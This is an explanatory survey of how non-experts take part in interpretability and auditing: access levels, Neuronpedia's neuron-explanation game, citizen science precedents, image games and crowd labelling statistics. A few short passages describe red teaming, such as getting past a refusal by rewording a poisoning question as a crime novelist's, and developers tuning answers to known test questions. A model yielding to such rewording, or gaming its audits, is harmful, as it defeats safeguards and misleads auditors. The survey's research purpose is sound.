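# Non-expert participation in interpretability and model auditing

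## Who takes part and what they examine

Non-experts, meaning people without professional training in machine learning, take part in both interpretability and model auditing. Interpretability is the study of the computation inside a model, and auditing is the systematic testing of a system to find out how it behaves and whom it harms. Specialists do most of both. In *WeAudit*, a study of a tool for audits by ordinary users, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) note that researchers and companies' own staff still conduct most audits, but that users often notice harmful behaviour those auditors missed. Non-experts now contribute by playing games, labelling text, handing over records of what a system showed them, entering contests and reporting flaws for pay.

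### Behaviour and internals

An examiner can study a model's behaviour, which is the output it gives in response to people's inputs, or its internals, which are numbers. These numbers include the weights, which training fixes, and the activations, which the model computes for each input. The choice depends first on what the examiner can access.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several levels of access to an AI system. A person with black-box access can send inputs and read outputs. This is enough to run a fixed set of test questions or to attack the model by hand, rewording a request until the model complies. A person with white-box access can also read weights and activations, compute gradients (which show how a small change in the input or the weights would alter the output) and fine-tune the model, that is, train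 it further on new examples. Grey-box access gives a partial view of the internals, such as the activations of some units. The paper also describes "outside-the-box" access, which covers information about how the developer built and deployed the system, including training data and internal test results.

They are pessimistic about what anyone can find by testing a model from outside. There are far too many possible inputs to try them all, so testers have to guess which ones matter, and they miss unusual failures. Black-box testers cannot examine a filter separately from the model behind it. A developer who knows the test questions can also adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

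*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any audit needs at least black-box access. Such access gives concrete evidence about the particular system under audit and works the same way whatever the model's design, and it suits AI systems because an auditor can query them repeatedly. The paper also argues that the results are guaranteed to be faithful to the system's behaviour in practice, though this seems true only for the inputs that somebody tried. Treating black-box access as a minimum is compatible with the view that it is not enough for an audit. The minimum matters a great deal for non-experts, because anyone with a chatbot account already has black-box access, whereas seeing the internals usually requires an organiser to put selected activations on a web page. A person reading that page has grey-box access at most, even if the organiser can see everything.

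### Neurons, features and the words for testing

A neuron is a computing unit of a neural network that combines numbers from other units, according to the network's weights, and passes on a single number called its activation. A neuron explanation is a short text that states which inputs make a neuron active. Someone can write one without any mathematics by reading the passages with the highest activations. For example, if a neuron in a language model has a high activation on "simmer", "whisk" and "marinade" and an activation near zero on "parliament" and "gearbox", the explanation could be "words about cooking".

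Researchers who began by studying single neurons found that neurons seem to respond to several kinds of thing at once (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*). A neuron that is active on words about cooking might also be active on words about sailing knots, and the label "words about cooking" would then be right for only half of its behaviour. Many researchers therefore look for features instead. A feature is a direction in the model's activations, a fixed mixture of many neurons meant to stand for one concept. The mixture for cooking would give a high total on recipes and a low one on knots.

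A common tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites the model's activations as a combination of a few features. In its simplest form it receives the list of activations x and has to rebuild it as a sum:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a direction, and each f (zero or positive) measures how strongly the corresponding feature is present. Training penalises the gap between x and the rebuilt version, and also penalises having many f values above zero. The second penalty pushes each feature towards something specific, and one may correspond to cooking, but this isn't guaranteed. Sharkey and colleagues list the lack of solid theoretical foundations for such methods among the field's open problems.

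Sharkey and colleagues divide interpretability into three steps: decomposing the network into parts, describing what each part does, and validating the description. The first step includes training sparse autoencoders, which is left to specialists. Non-experts can help with the other two, because both can consist of reading passages and judging whether a phrase fits them. Validation is necessary because networks often rely on cues that would not occur to a person. They mention image models that identified fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. A volunteer looking at the photographs that activate a neuron in such a model would very likely write "fish". This type of explanation also covers only what activates a component. Learning how the component affects the output requires changing its activation and observing the result, which requires white-box access.

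Auditing and red teaming both study a model's behaviour. An audit, as defined above, looks for patterns. For example, an auditor might ask an image generator for a hundred pictures of "a cook" and a hundred of "a head chef" and compare who appears in them. Red teaming is testing a model by trying to make it fail, and a single success counts as a finding. A red-teamer might ask how to poison a dish and, when the model refuses, ask again while posing as a crime novelist. Companies do not keep the two terms distinct. Some of the practitioners Deng and colleagues interviewed, employees who have to interpret audit findings and act on them, used "red teaming" for what researchers call user auditing.

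### Who counts as a non-expert

A non-expert here is a participant without professional training in machine learning, interpretability or security, and these participants otherwise have little in common.

Crowdworkers do small paid tasks through online platforms. All seven practitioners in the first round of interviews by Deng and colleagues used these platforms to recruit testers from outside their teams. Volunteers work unpaid, out of curiosity, for enjoyment or to contribute to research. Affected users, such as job applicants or viewers of a video feed, have a stake in how the system treats them. Students take part as coursework and may be on their way to becoming specialists. Professionals from other fields, such as nurses, lawyers and translators, bring their own training. These groups can overlap, as when a nurse whose hospital buys a note-writing assistant is both a professional and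 an affected user. They also call for different precautions. Crowdworkers paid per task have a reason to hurry, while volunteers choose what interests them and may leave the dull parts of a system unexamined.

Non-experts' knowledge of other subjects can matter more than their lack of technical expertise, especially in judging whether an output is harmful, because harm depends on what happens once the output reaches people. A nurse knows how a tired patient at home will read an ambiguous dosage instruction. A native speaker of a language with few speakers knows that a word the dictionary lists as neutral is an insult when an outsider uses it. A machine-learning specialist may be better at getting the model to produce either output but still be unable to tell that anything is wrong with it.

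Those two cases are illustrations, but research on image generators supports the same conclusion. Deng and colleagues describe a study in which Mack and colleagues asked people with disabilities to review generated pictures of disabled people. The reviewers identified several stereotypes, including that disabled people mostly use wheelchairs and are sad, lonely and inactive. In their own preliminary study, Deng and colleagues watched eleven people aged 18 to 80, ten of whom had never used an image generator, search one for harmful biases. One participant had more to say about pictures of places where they had lived, and another spotted biases more easily in pictures of familiar occupations. However, most participants did not draw on their own experience until the researchers told them to, so organisers have to ask for this knowledge. The evidence is small and qualitative, and it supports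 the claim that affected people see some things specialists miss, not that they are better auditors overall.

### What participants supply

The most useful way to group contributions is by what people provide. Players of a game on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing the internals of models, provide explanations. People who audit the systems they use provide judgements of harm, and bounty programmes pay for such judgements or for successful attacks.

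| What the person supplies | Example | Access needed | Skill needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| An explanation | "Words about cooking", for a neuron | Grey-box: activations on display | Seeing what a set of examples has in common |
| A label | Marking which passages concern cooking, so that researchers can test an explanation | None beyond the passages | Careful reading |
| A judgement of harm | Reporting that a chatbot's advice on infant feeding is dangerous | Black-box | Knowledge of the setting or of the people affected |
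| A record of use | Handing over a log of recommended videos | An ordinary user's account | Exporting a file or installing a tool |
| An attempt to break the system | Rewording a refused request until the model complies | Black-box | Persistence and inventiveness |

The first two forms concern a model's internals and the other three concern its behaviour. None of them requires participants to program, but they all need an organiser who can combine many separate contributions into a result. Other sciences have worked on that problem for longer.

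### The precedent of citizen science

Citizen science is research in which members of the public do part of the work. Its best-known success began in 2007, when astronomers at Oxford had images of nearly 900,000 galaxies, more than they could look at. *Galaxy Zoo* (Lintott, Schawinski and colleagues, 2008) describes how they put the images on a website and asked visitors to sort them into six categories, including elliptical galaxies, three kinds of spiral and mergers. A newcomer read a short tutorial and had to classify more than 11 of 15 test galaxies correctly. About 100,000 people took part, and each galaxy received 38 classifications on average.

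To combine the votes, the team threw out the work of 36 users who had classified the same galaxies suspiciously often and gave everyone else a weight of one. It then raised the weight of users who tended to agree with the majority, lowered the weight of those who did not, recalculated the votes, and repeated this until the weights settled. A galaxy entered the "clean" catalogue if at least 80% of the weighted vote agreed on its type. Agreement with professional astronomers' catalogues was better than 90% in most comparisons. In one comparison, the volunteers and a professional disagreed about the direction of the spiral arms in ten galaxies, and inspection showed that the professional's catalogue was wrong about all ten. In *Galaxy Zoo 2*, Willett, Lintott and Bamford (2013) asked volunteers more detailed questions about 304,122 galaxies and again found agreement with professionals in at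 least 90% of classifications.

Lintott and colleagues warn that their weighting favours the majority even when it is wrong. When they showed volunteers mirror images of the galaxies, they found a bias towards seeing spiral arms as anticlockwise, which more votes would not have removed. The volunteers also called some galaxies elliptical when astronomers did not, apparently because the instructions never mentioned disks.

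In Foldit, a computer game launched in 2008, members of the public bend and twist a model of a protein in search of its natural shape, and the software scores every new arrangement by its energy. Franzoni and Sauermann (2013) report in *Crowd Science* that players took less than three weeks to work out the fairly detailed structure of a viral protein that had puzzled crystallographers for over a decade. *Determining crystal structures through crowdsourcing and coursework* describes a later contest between trained crystallographers, undergraduates, Foldit players and algorithms, in which a team of Foldit players built the most accurate structure.

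A score steers players towards whatever it rewards. In *Reconstructing biological molecules with help from video gamers*, Petrides, Joosten and colleagues (2025) set players to repair 58 poor structures from a public database. Overall structural quality was better in 43 cases when automated refinement started from the players' version. Fit to the experimental data changed significantly in only eight cases, improving in four and worsening in four. The gains were in geometry, which the game's score strongly promotes.

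Two conditions stand out in these successes. First, organisers can cut the task into small pieces. Franzoni and Sauermann point out that the right label for one galaxy does not depend on the label of any other, so thousands of people can work in parallel without talking to each other. They contrast this with Polymath, where mathematicians developed proofs together on a blog and had to keep up with each other's comments, which limits how many can usefully join. Second, organisers can check the answers. Rafner, Gajdacz and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Citizen Science Through the Lens of Hybrid Intelligence*, distinguish two ways to do this. Projects with no objective score, such as galaxy labelling, rely on consensus among several people, while projects such as Foldit have a mathematical model that lets a computer grade any proposed solution. Consensus is the weaker check and works only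 while people judge independently. Sauermann (2025), in *When the public does science*, cautions that the advantage of having many people fades if they imitate one another.

Ways of examining AI systems vary in how well they meet these conditions. Explaining one neuron is a small, separate task, but it is unclear what the explanation can be checked against. Users can also judge outputs one at a time. If they disagree about whether a picture demeans them, the disagreement may be noise to average away, as with a blurred galaxy, or it may be the finding. An attack on a chatbot has a clear result when the model prints something it should have refused, but the result is much less clear when the complaint is that its advice was subtly unfair. A single record of somebody's video feed proves little, so auditors have to work out how many records they need and from whom.

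## Games in which players explain neurons and images

The website Neuronpedia began as an attempt to have the public explain neurons, much as Galaxy Zoo had the public sort galaxies. Lin (2025), in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*, dates the project to the summer of 2023. Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer who was new to AI, built a game in which players wrote neuron explanations and a language model graded them. He hoped to use the results to train a model to explain neurons accurately.

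### How the Neuronpedia game worked

Players worked on GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that is tiny by current standards, and the first set of puzzles covered one of its twelve layers. For each neuron, players saw the passages that activated it most and any existing explanations. They could vote for an explanation, write a new one or skip. Each new explanation was scored, and the player learned whether it beat the best score so far. Skipping also earned a point, because Lin did not want people to vote for a bad explanation just to get the point. Each scoring cost about $0.24, which he paid himself, so he limited players to three new explanations a day and later raised the limit to ten.

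An "advanced mode" let players type in text and see how active the neuron was on it. This was the closest the game came to an experiment, because players no longer depended on passages the site had picked. In the comments on Neuronpedia, one player with a hunch about titles such as "the Elder" wrote a sentence about characters in a computer game. The neuron was active on both uses of "the", but only very weakly on one of them.

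For the public release, Lin turned the site into a role-playing game with pixel art, levels and a shop. Besides writing explanations, players could check other people's in "Dig Mode", which earned them bones to spend on hats for themselves and their pets. Lin had not found time to make these checks count towards the scores, so the language model alone still scored the explanations.

### How a language model grades an explanation

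Lin took his scoring method from OpenAI. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to write and grade explanations of the neurons in GPT-2. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI* describes the three steps. First, GPT-4 reads passages marked with the neuron's activations and writes an explanation. Then, without seeing the activations, it uses the explanation to predict how active the neuron will be on each token (a word or part of one). Finally, a program compares the predictions with the real activations to produce the simulation score. In Lin's game, the player did the first step instead of GPT-4, and the other two steps stayed the same.

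The score is the correlation between the two lists of numbers. If x stands for the real activations, y for the predicted ones, and x̄ and ȳ for their averages, then:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

The result is 1 when the predictions rise and fall perfectly in step with the real activations, and close to 0 when the two are unrelated. Suppose the sentence is "She whisked the warm marinade", the neuron is the one for cooking words, and three players have each submitted an explanation. The numbers in this example are invented.

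| Token | Real activation | Predicted from "words about cooking" | Predicted from "verbs for preparing food" | Predicted from "words about temperature" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| whisked | 8 | 9 | 10 | 0 |
| the | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| warm | 1 | 3 | 0 | 9 |
| marinade | 6 | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| **Score** | | **0.98** | **0.75** | **−0.25** |

The real activations average 3, so they differ from their average by −3, 5, −3, −2 and 3. The predictions from "words about cooking" average 4 and differ from it by −4, 5, −4, −1 and 4. Multiplying the matching differences gives 12, 25, 12, 2 and 12, which total 63. The squared differences total 56 for the real activations and 74 for the predictions, and the square root of 56 × 74 is about 64.4. Dividing 63 by 64.4 gives a score of 0.98. "Verbs for preparing food" loses points because it misses the marinade, and "words about temperature"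 scores below zero because nearly all its predicted activity is on the wrong word. Halving every prediction in a column would leave its score unchanged, since correlation doesn't depend on scale. Real scores use the same arithmetic on far more than five tokens.

A high score therefore means that the explanation helped one language model predict the neuron's activity, which does not guarantee that the explanation is right. Lin considered this one of the game's most serious flaws. If a neuron's top passages contain "blue cat", "white cat" and "black cat", the best explanation is "cat with a colour before it", but he found that "the word 'cat'" often scored higher.

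This could happen in at least two ways. The grading model may wrongly predict from the longer explanation that the neuron also activates somewhat on the colour. If the real activations for "the blue cat sat" are 0, 0, 9 and 0, predictions of 0, 0, 10 and 0 from "the word 'cat'" correlate perfectly with them, while predictions of 0, 4, 9 and 0 from the more accurate explanation have a correlation of only 0.90. The choice of passages could also cause the problem. In answers to donors on Manifund's crowdfunding page *Platform for interpretability researchers, especially those creating/using Sparse Autoencoders*, Lin explained that the scoring used the neuron's top known passages. If every cat in those passages has a colour, none of them can show that the shorter explanation is too broad. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) criticises evaluations of this kind because they never check whether all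 the inputs that fit an explanation activate the neuron. The correlation measure is less of a problem than the sampling, since it was one of only five measures out of 18 to pass the sanity checks in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025).

Even explanations with high scores were less accurate than the scores suggested. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) examined GPT-4's explanations for the 0.6% of neurons that GPT-4 itself had graded as well explained. These explanations had a precision of 0.64 as predictions of when a neuron would be active, so about a third of the activity they predicted did not occur.

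The score also doesn't measure how a neuron affects the output. OpenAI's summary of the method gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. The neuron might help the model capitalize the next word or count sentences, but the explanation "full stops" would get the same score either way.

### What the players produced

The project's own figures for explanations and their scores vary. Lin first reported that players wrote more than 3,000 explanations during the test period, and that over half scored higher than GPT-4's. He later reported more than 10,000, half of which scored higher. An update on the Manifund page gives a total of about 20,000, but it is unclear whether this includes machine-written explanations, which might account for the gap.

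The claim that half of the players' explanations scored higher than GPT-4's is hard to interpret. GPT-4 had written the site's initial explanations, so players often could see its answer before writing their own. The ordinary mode did not show who had written an explanation, but the advanced mode showed both the author and the score. Players could also try again. One player on Neuronpedia apologised for "spamming answers" while testing whether a different phrasing would score better, and another resubmitted because a first answer, which the player thought slightly better, had not registered as beating GPT. Players who thought an existing explanation was good could simply vote for it, so new explanations were probably concentrated on neurons that GPT-4 had explained badly. The figure is also a share of explanations rather than neurons, and several explanations might concern the same neuron.

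A GPT model both competed against the players and judged the answers, so it may have scored phrasing like its own higher than theirs. Players complained that a correct answer ranked very low and that an incorrect one by GPT earned more points. These complaints show that the scoring could go wrong, but not how often it did.

Two equally good writers should each win about half the time. Players won half with the advantages of seeing GPT-4's answer and having extra attempts, which does not suggest that they were much better than GPT-4, at least by GPT-4's own standard. GPT-4's explanations were also not hard to beat. OpenAI reports that the vast majority scored poorly and that just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons, about one in 300, had explanations that reached 0.8. OpenAI also had paid contractors write explanations and concluded that GPT-4's were worse. This is probably better evidence than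 the game that humans could beat the GPT-4 of 2023, because a study can control what each side sees.

It isn't clear how many of the players were non-experts. Lin designed the game for people with no technical knowledge, but he first announced it only on LessWrong, an online forum whose readers follow AI closely, and the early version required an account on GitHub, a site for programmers. He later added other ways to log in. His published totals do not separate programmers from other players, so they do not measure how well the general public explains neurons.

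The game did show that people notice details in the passages that a vague summary misses. One player advised the others that many neurons concern specific keywords or turns of phrase, whereas most of the automatic suggestions named a sentiment or a topic. Another described a neuron as active on governmental and trade abbreviations, mainly on the first token after an opening bracket, which is specific enough to be easy to test and, if it is wrong, to disprove.

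### Objections from the first players

The most common objection on LessWrong was that many neurons are "polysemantic", meaning they have no single meaning. One commenter thought this problem was close to insurmountable for the game, but that the website could still work. He suggested adding a button for neurons that seemed to be a "polysemantic mess". Players of the finished game also used that phrase in their comments, and one could find nothing in common between "shalt thou" and "comes".

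Lin replied that players could join the meanings with "or". An explanation such as "the letter c in a word or names of towns near Berlin" should earn credit for each half if the neuron was active on both. He acknowledged that the list becomes unwieldy with four or five meanings, and that someone could reorder the list and claim it as new. Separate explanations for each meaning would avoid this but would split the vote. He also agreed that the game needed something better than "skip" for neurons that nobody could explain, since a player's failure to find a pattern is useful information.

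Later automated work explains a neuron's concepts separately. *NeuronScope* (2026) treats the passages that activate a neuron as a mixture of groups, one for each concept, and looks for the highest-scoring explanation of each group. A single sentence no longer has to cover both the letter c and the towns near Berlin. A game could in principle do the same by asking players to sort the passages into piles before explaining them.

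Another objection was that single neurons might be the wrong thing to explain. One commenter pointed out that two neurons can activate on similar words but have entirely different functions, depending on what they read from and write to the residual stream, the running set of numbers that each layer of the model adds to. He thought a list of top passages would never be enough to explain many neurons. Lin had listed this risk in his announcement among the reasons the project might fail, and he replied that moving beyond neurons was a high priority. By its public release, the game also included features from sparse autoencoders, about 3,000 of which were usable. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) later supported this choice, finding such features much easier to interpret than neurons. But the change addressed only part of the objection, because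 a feature's top passages don't show what it does in the model either.

Several players also worried that seeing an existing explanation would bias their own, and one avoided looking at it until he had formed an opinion. While explanations were visible, votes for them could not count as independent judgements. Lin kept them visible because he feared that near-duplicates would split the vote. If some people voted for "banana" and others for "bananas", a worse explanation such as "cherry" might win. He agreed that hiding the explanations and merging similar ones automatically was worth trying.

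Lin himself raised a game design problem. Winning a word puzzle feels fair because the puzzle has a solution, but a neuron may have no right answer that fits in a short phrase, and a player who finds a good one may still get a low score. In Foldit, by contrast, scientists could check the structures players built against experimental data.

### Why the game closed

Neuronpedia closed the game in early 2024, after less than a year. Lin writes that the game was "catering to one facet of a specific research question" and that the platform could help more researchers in other ways. He credits the change of direction to Joseph Bloom, an interpretability researcher who was training sparse autoencoders. *Announcing Neuronpedia* describes the redesigned platform as a place where researchers can publish features, search them and test them on new text.

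The number of features probably mattered too, although Lin does not give it as the reason. Bloom's set for GPT-2 small alone, already an old model, contained about 295,000 features. Players had written roughly 10,000 explanations in a little more than half a year, and at that pace they would have needed more than a decade to explain every feature in that set. Automatic explanations were easier to produce, but those on the new platform came from GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker model than GPT-4, and the announcement described them as "not currently amazing".

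By March 2025 Neuronpedia held more than 50 million explanations, for over 60 million features and other components from 11 models. The players' 10,000 explanations would make up about 0.02% of that total. Lin does not say how many of the explanations came from people and how many from machines, but people probably wrote only a small fraction. The rest are usually generated automatically. For example, Neuronpedia credits the explanation for one feature of the model Llama 3.1 8B, "references to validation and player interactions in games", to the small model GPT-4o mini, at the request of a bot.

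While the game was still running, a donor on the Manifund page asked whether the network could generate the explanations itself. Lin answered that it already did, but that the game needed people because the machine's explanations weren't very good. That reason for using human players weakens as models improve. The original plan would also have reduced the need for players, since it aimed to train a model to replace them. Lin's history of the project does not mention that such a model was produced. Neuronpedia's *Introduction* now describes the site as an open-source platform for interpretability research.

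### Describing and highlighting images

Neurons in vision models are active on images, or parts of images, rather than passages of text. People were writing explanations for such neurons before Neuronpedia existed. MILAN, a system that MIT researchers published in 2022, used descriptions from a paid labelling task rather than a game. Crowdworkers looked at sets of image regions that strongly activated a neuron and wrote what the regions had in common. The researchers trained MILAN on these descriptions so that it could describe new neurons without human help, and they measured how well its output agreed with what people had written.

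MILAN picks the description d that maximizes, roughly, log p(d | E) − log p(d), where E is the set of image regions. The first term is high when the description fits these regions, and the second penalizes descriptions that would fit almost anything, such as "objects". Neuronpedia's score lacked this safeguard. The researchers then used the descriptions to audit and repair models. They found neurons sensitive to faces in models trained on pictures with the faces obscured, and they made a classifier more robust by removing neurons that reacted to misleading text in the image.

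ClickMe, an online game from Brown University, collects image locations instead of words. Players click on the parts of an image that they think will best help an AI recognise it, according to *Training AI to see more like humans*, an article by the US National Science Foundation, which partly funded the project. The AI is shown only the parts they have clicked, so random clicking is a poor strategy. Thousands of people have played, producing tens of millions of interactions.

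These clicks record what people find informative in an image; they do not explain any existing model. The researchers use them in a training procedure called neural harmonization, which pushes a model to rely on the same parts of the image as the players did. The project aims to reduce errors that people rarely make, such as missing a stop sign because graffiti covers part of it. NSF gives no figure for the improvement. Training on locations also has a limit, because a model may focus on the right part of an image and still use the wrong information there. If it focuses on a cat's nose, for example, it may be relying on the nose, the whiskers or the texture of the fur.

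### Guessing games that test explanations

People can also judge explanations that a technique has produced. *Eye into AI* (Morrison, Jain and colleagues, 2023) uses a game to compare three techniques for explaining why the network GoogLeNet put a picture in a certain class, such as "parrot" or "train". LIME fits a simple model to the network's predictions and highlights the patches of the picture that matter most. Grad-CAM uses the activations in one of the network's last layers to highlight connected areas. Feature visualisation generates an image that makes a chosen neuron as active as possible, and these images tend to look like abstract paintings.

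The game had two roles. As an explainer, the player saw a picture and ten pieces of explanation in random order, and chose the four that would best help somebody else guess what the picture showed. The ten were the technique's five highest-ranked and five lowest-ranked pieces, but the player didn't know this. As a guesser, the player saw one piece of explanation, then another every ten seconds up to a total of four, and typed guesses as fast as possible. Correct guesses from fewer pieces earned more points. In some rounds the pieces were random, to show how well players could guess without a real explanation.

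Morrison and colleagues paid 50 people to play, using 39 pictures that the network had classified correctly. Explainers picked from the technique's top five 86% of the time for Grad-CAM, 68.5% for LIME and 59% for feature visualisation, compared with the 50% expected by chance. After a single piece, 54% of guessers were right with Grad-CAM and 36% with LIME, compared with 8% and 6% with the random versions. Only ten of the 50 players guessed correctly from feature visualisations and one from the random version, a difference too small to be statistically significant in a group of this size. One player complained that the explanations for a strawberry looked like colourful paintings of animals.

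The advantage shrank as players saw more of the picture. Over all four pieces, LIME no longer did significantly better than the random patches that served as Grad-CAM's baseline. By then players could see a good part of the image, which may be enough to recognise a train wherever the patches are.

A bigger problem is that a correct guess cannot show whether an explanation is faithful to the model. The players knew nothing about the network's computation, and the network was right about every picture. An explanation that highlights the parrot will help people guess "parrot" even if the network relied on the branch. The game does measure whether people can make sense of an explanation, which is worth knowing. Morrison and colleagues recommend telling players to guess the model's answer and adding pictures that the model gets wrong, on which a player who simply recognised the object would lose.

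The study is more encouraging about who can play. Of the 50 players, 70% did not consider themselves knowledgeable about AI, 80% found it clear how to play, and 70% wanted to continue. However, the players were paid, with a bonus for the top half, so these results don't show that volunteers would take part. The planned multiplayer version had not been built yet, so no real guesser saw the explainers' choices.

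In *Interpretable Network Visualizations*, Bianchi, De Santis and colleagues (2024) used a guessing game, Deep Reveal, to collect labels for a model's internals. They took 50 pictures that a network had classified correctly, recorded the regions where its units were most active in each of nine layers, and grouped units that concentrated on the same region. This gave 1,954 groups to label. Players saw only the region belonging to one group and had to guess the picture's class from a list. They could uncover more of the picture up to five times, losing points for doing so, and then typed in which features had revealed the class.

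The order of these steps matters because people who see the whole picture tend to name its subject, so a patch of grass becomes "soccer field". Hiding the rest of the picture makes them look at the patch. Bianchi and colleagues then merged similar labels by computer and ranked them by how many players had used each one. A label's score fell slightly for each hint its players had needed, and the label counted only a quarter as much if all of them had guessed wrong. The researchers used screening pictures to identify players whose answers were not trustworthy.

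Some networks recognise the tench, a freshwater fish, by the fishermen's fingers. The players' highest-ranked labels for the tench in the last layer included "person". A separate test, which measures how strongly a concept the researcher chooses influences the network's answer, confirmed that people in the picture mattered. Hiding most of the picture seems to have let players name a cue that the network should not have relied on.

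The same design also produced mistakes. In a picture of a church, one group of units concentrated mostly on the sky, but players labelled it "steeple" and "cross" because those details helped them guess. The software did not recognise "cross" and "crucifix" as synonyms. Players also struggled to name features of unfamiliar objects. Experts would have the vocabulary, but Bianchi and colleagues warn that relying on them too much could make the network's features look more specific than they are. Most of the 210 participants were computer engineering students, so Deep Reveal is weak evidence about the general public. Bianchi and colleagues also suggest that a language model could one day supply the labels, which would make the explanations fully automatic but less transparent.

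## Using crowd labels to test explanations of neurons

Machines now write most neuron explanations, but someone still has to check whether the explanations are right. A researcher can show people an explanation, such as "lighthouses", and a set of pictures, and have them mark the ones that contain a lighthouse. The researcher then compares these labels with the neuron's activations. The hard parts are choosing which pictures to show and deciding how far to trust the answers.

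### Why the strongest inputs mislead

Crowd studies of neuron explanations have typically shown raters only the inputs with the highest activations. An invented example illustrates the problem with this. Suppose a neuron in an image model is tested on 1,000 pictures. Its activation is 10 on ten pictures of lighthouses, 5 on forty pictures of sailing boats, and 0 on the other 950. Two hundred of the 1,000 pictures show buildings, including the ten lighthouses but none of the boats.

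| Explanation | Fits among the ten strongest pictures | Correlation over all 1,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|
| "Buildings" | 10 of 10 | 0.07 |
| "Lighthouses" | 10 of 10 | 0.71 |
| "Lighthouses or sailing boats" | 10 of 10 | 0.95 |

Raters who see only the ten pictures that activate the neuron most strongly will give all three explanations full marks, because all ten show lighthouses. They won't see the 190 pictures of buildings that leave the neuron inactive, which show that "buildings" is far too broad, or the pictures of boats that activate it more weakly, which show that "lighthouses" is too narrow.

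An explanation's recall is the share of the neuron's active inputs that fit it. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* proposes two sanity checks for such measures. The Missing Labels Test removes labels from pictures that contain the concept, and the Extra Labels Test adds labels to pictures that don't. Both changes make the labels worse, so a sound measure should give a lower score. Recall fails the Extra Labels Test because adding labels can never reduce it. If raters marked every picture as a lighthouse, the explanation "lighthouse" would have perfect recall.

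Adding some random pictures to those that activate the neuron most strongly also fails the checks. In the example, ten random pictures might include two ordinary buildings and no boats. Over those ten and the ten lighthouses, "buildings" would have a correlation of about 0.82 with the neuron's activations, compared with 0.07 over the whole collection. Lighthouses make up half of this sample but only 1% of the collection, so the sample leaves out most of the buildings that are evidence against the explanation.

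### Correlation with people's labels

*Beyond Top Activations*, by a team at the University of California San Diego, therefore measures explanations over a whole collection of pictures. The measure is the correlation between the neuron's activations and the labels:

ρ = (1/N) Σ āᵢc̄ᵢ

Here N is the number of pictures, aᵢ is the neuron's activation on picture i, and cᵢ is 1 if the picture contains the concept and 0 if it doesn't. The bars mean that each value has been standardized by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. This is the same correlation as in the simulation score, except that labels replace a language model's predictions. The score falls when pictures that fit the explanation leave the neuron inactive, and when pictures that don't fit it activate the neuron.

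The formula is expensive to use because it needs a label for every picture. The team used 50,000 pictures from ImageNet, a large collection that researchers use to train and test image classifiers. They recruited raters on the crowdwork platform Amazon Mechanical Turk and accepted only workers in the United States who had more than 10,000 approved tasks and an approval rate above 98%. Each task showed one explanation and 15 pictures, took about 15 seconds and cost six cents, of which the worker received five. One label therefore cost 0.4 cents. With three raters for each picture, testing one explanation on all 50,000 would cost $600, and the team estimated that a study of a few thousand neurons could cost about $1 million.

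### Choosing which pictures to label

A small random sample would be cheaper, but most concepts are rare. If 50 of the 50,000 pictures show a lighthouse, about five in six random samples of 180 pictures will contain no lighthouses. Every label for "lighthouse" would then be "no", and researchers could not use the labels to distinguish a good explanation of a lighthouse neuron from a bad one.

The team used importance sampling, a statistical method that draws informative cases more often and then corrects for having done so. The ideal chance of drawing a picture is proportional to the size of its contribution to the correlation:

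q*(xᵢ) ∝ |āᵢc̄ᵢ|

This formula can't be used as it stands, since it contains the labels that the study is meant to collect. The team replaced them with guesses from SigLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches a picture. They then mixed the resulting probabilities with a uniform draw, in which every picture has the same chance p:

q(x) = 0.8 × q_SigLIP(x) + 0.2 × p(x)

The correction comes when they add up the results. For a sample S of n pictures, the estimate is:

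ρ ≈ (1/n) Σ āᵢc̄ᵢ × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ), summed over the pictures in S

A picture that was 50 times as likely to be drawn as under a uniform draw counts for one-fiftieth as much. The mixture of strongest and random pictures lacked this correction. The uniform part of the draw ensures that raters sometimes see pictures that SigLIP wrongly ruled out. It also keeps each picture's chance of being drawn to at least a fifth of its uniform chance, so no picture can count for more than five times its normal weight and dominate the estimate.

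According to *Beyond Top Activations*, this method needed about a thirteenth as many pictures to reach the same accuracy. The benefit depended heavily on how well SigLIP recognised the concept. For about half of the neurons in one test, SigLIP recognised the concept almost perfectly, and 180 guided pictures gave an average error of 9%, compared with 68% for 180 random ones. When SigLIP did little better than chance, the error was almost the same with guided pictures (26.8%) as with random ones (27.1%). Guidance therefore reduces labelling the least for concepts that machines can't recognise, which are the ones that most need labels from people.

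### Combining raters who make mistakes

The crowdworkers gave the wrong answer about 23% of the time. When a concept is rare, this error rate makes most of the positive labels wrong. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 pictures contain a lighthouse and one person labels them all with that error rate. That person would correctly mark about 8 of the 10 lighthouses but also mark about 228 of the 990 other pictures, so only about 3% of the marked pictures would show a lighthouse. If a neuron were equally active on those 10 lighthouse pictures and inactive on all the others, "lighthouses" would be a perfect explanation. The neuron's activity would have a correlation of 1 with the true labels, but only about 0.13 with this person's labels.

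The majority vote of three raters is still wrong about 13% of the time. It wrongly labels about 133 pictures as containing a lighthouse, against 9 it labels correctly as containing one, and the perfect explanation scores only about 0.21. A majority vote treats "yes" and "no" as equally likely before anyone has looked, although 99% of the pictures contain no lighthouse.

The team's alternative, Bayes Rating Aggregation, takes the rarity of the concept into account. Let π be the prior, meaning the probability that the concept is present before anyone votes, and let η be the raters' error rate. If k out of m raters say yes, the probability that the concept is present is:

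P(present | votes) = π(1 − η)ᵏηᵐ⁻ᵏ / [π(1 − η)ᵏηᵐ⁻ᵏ + (1 − π)ηᵏ(1 − η)ᵐ⁻ᵏ]

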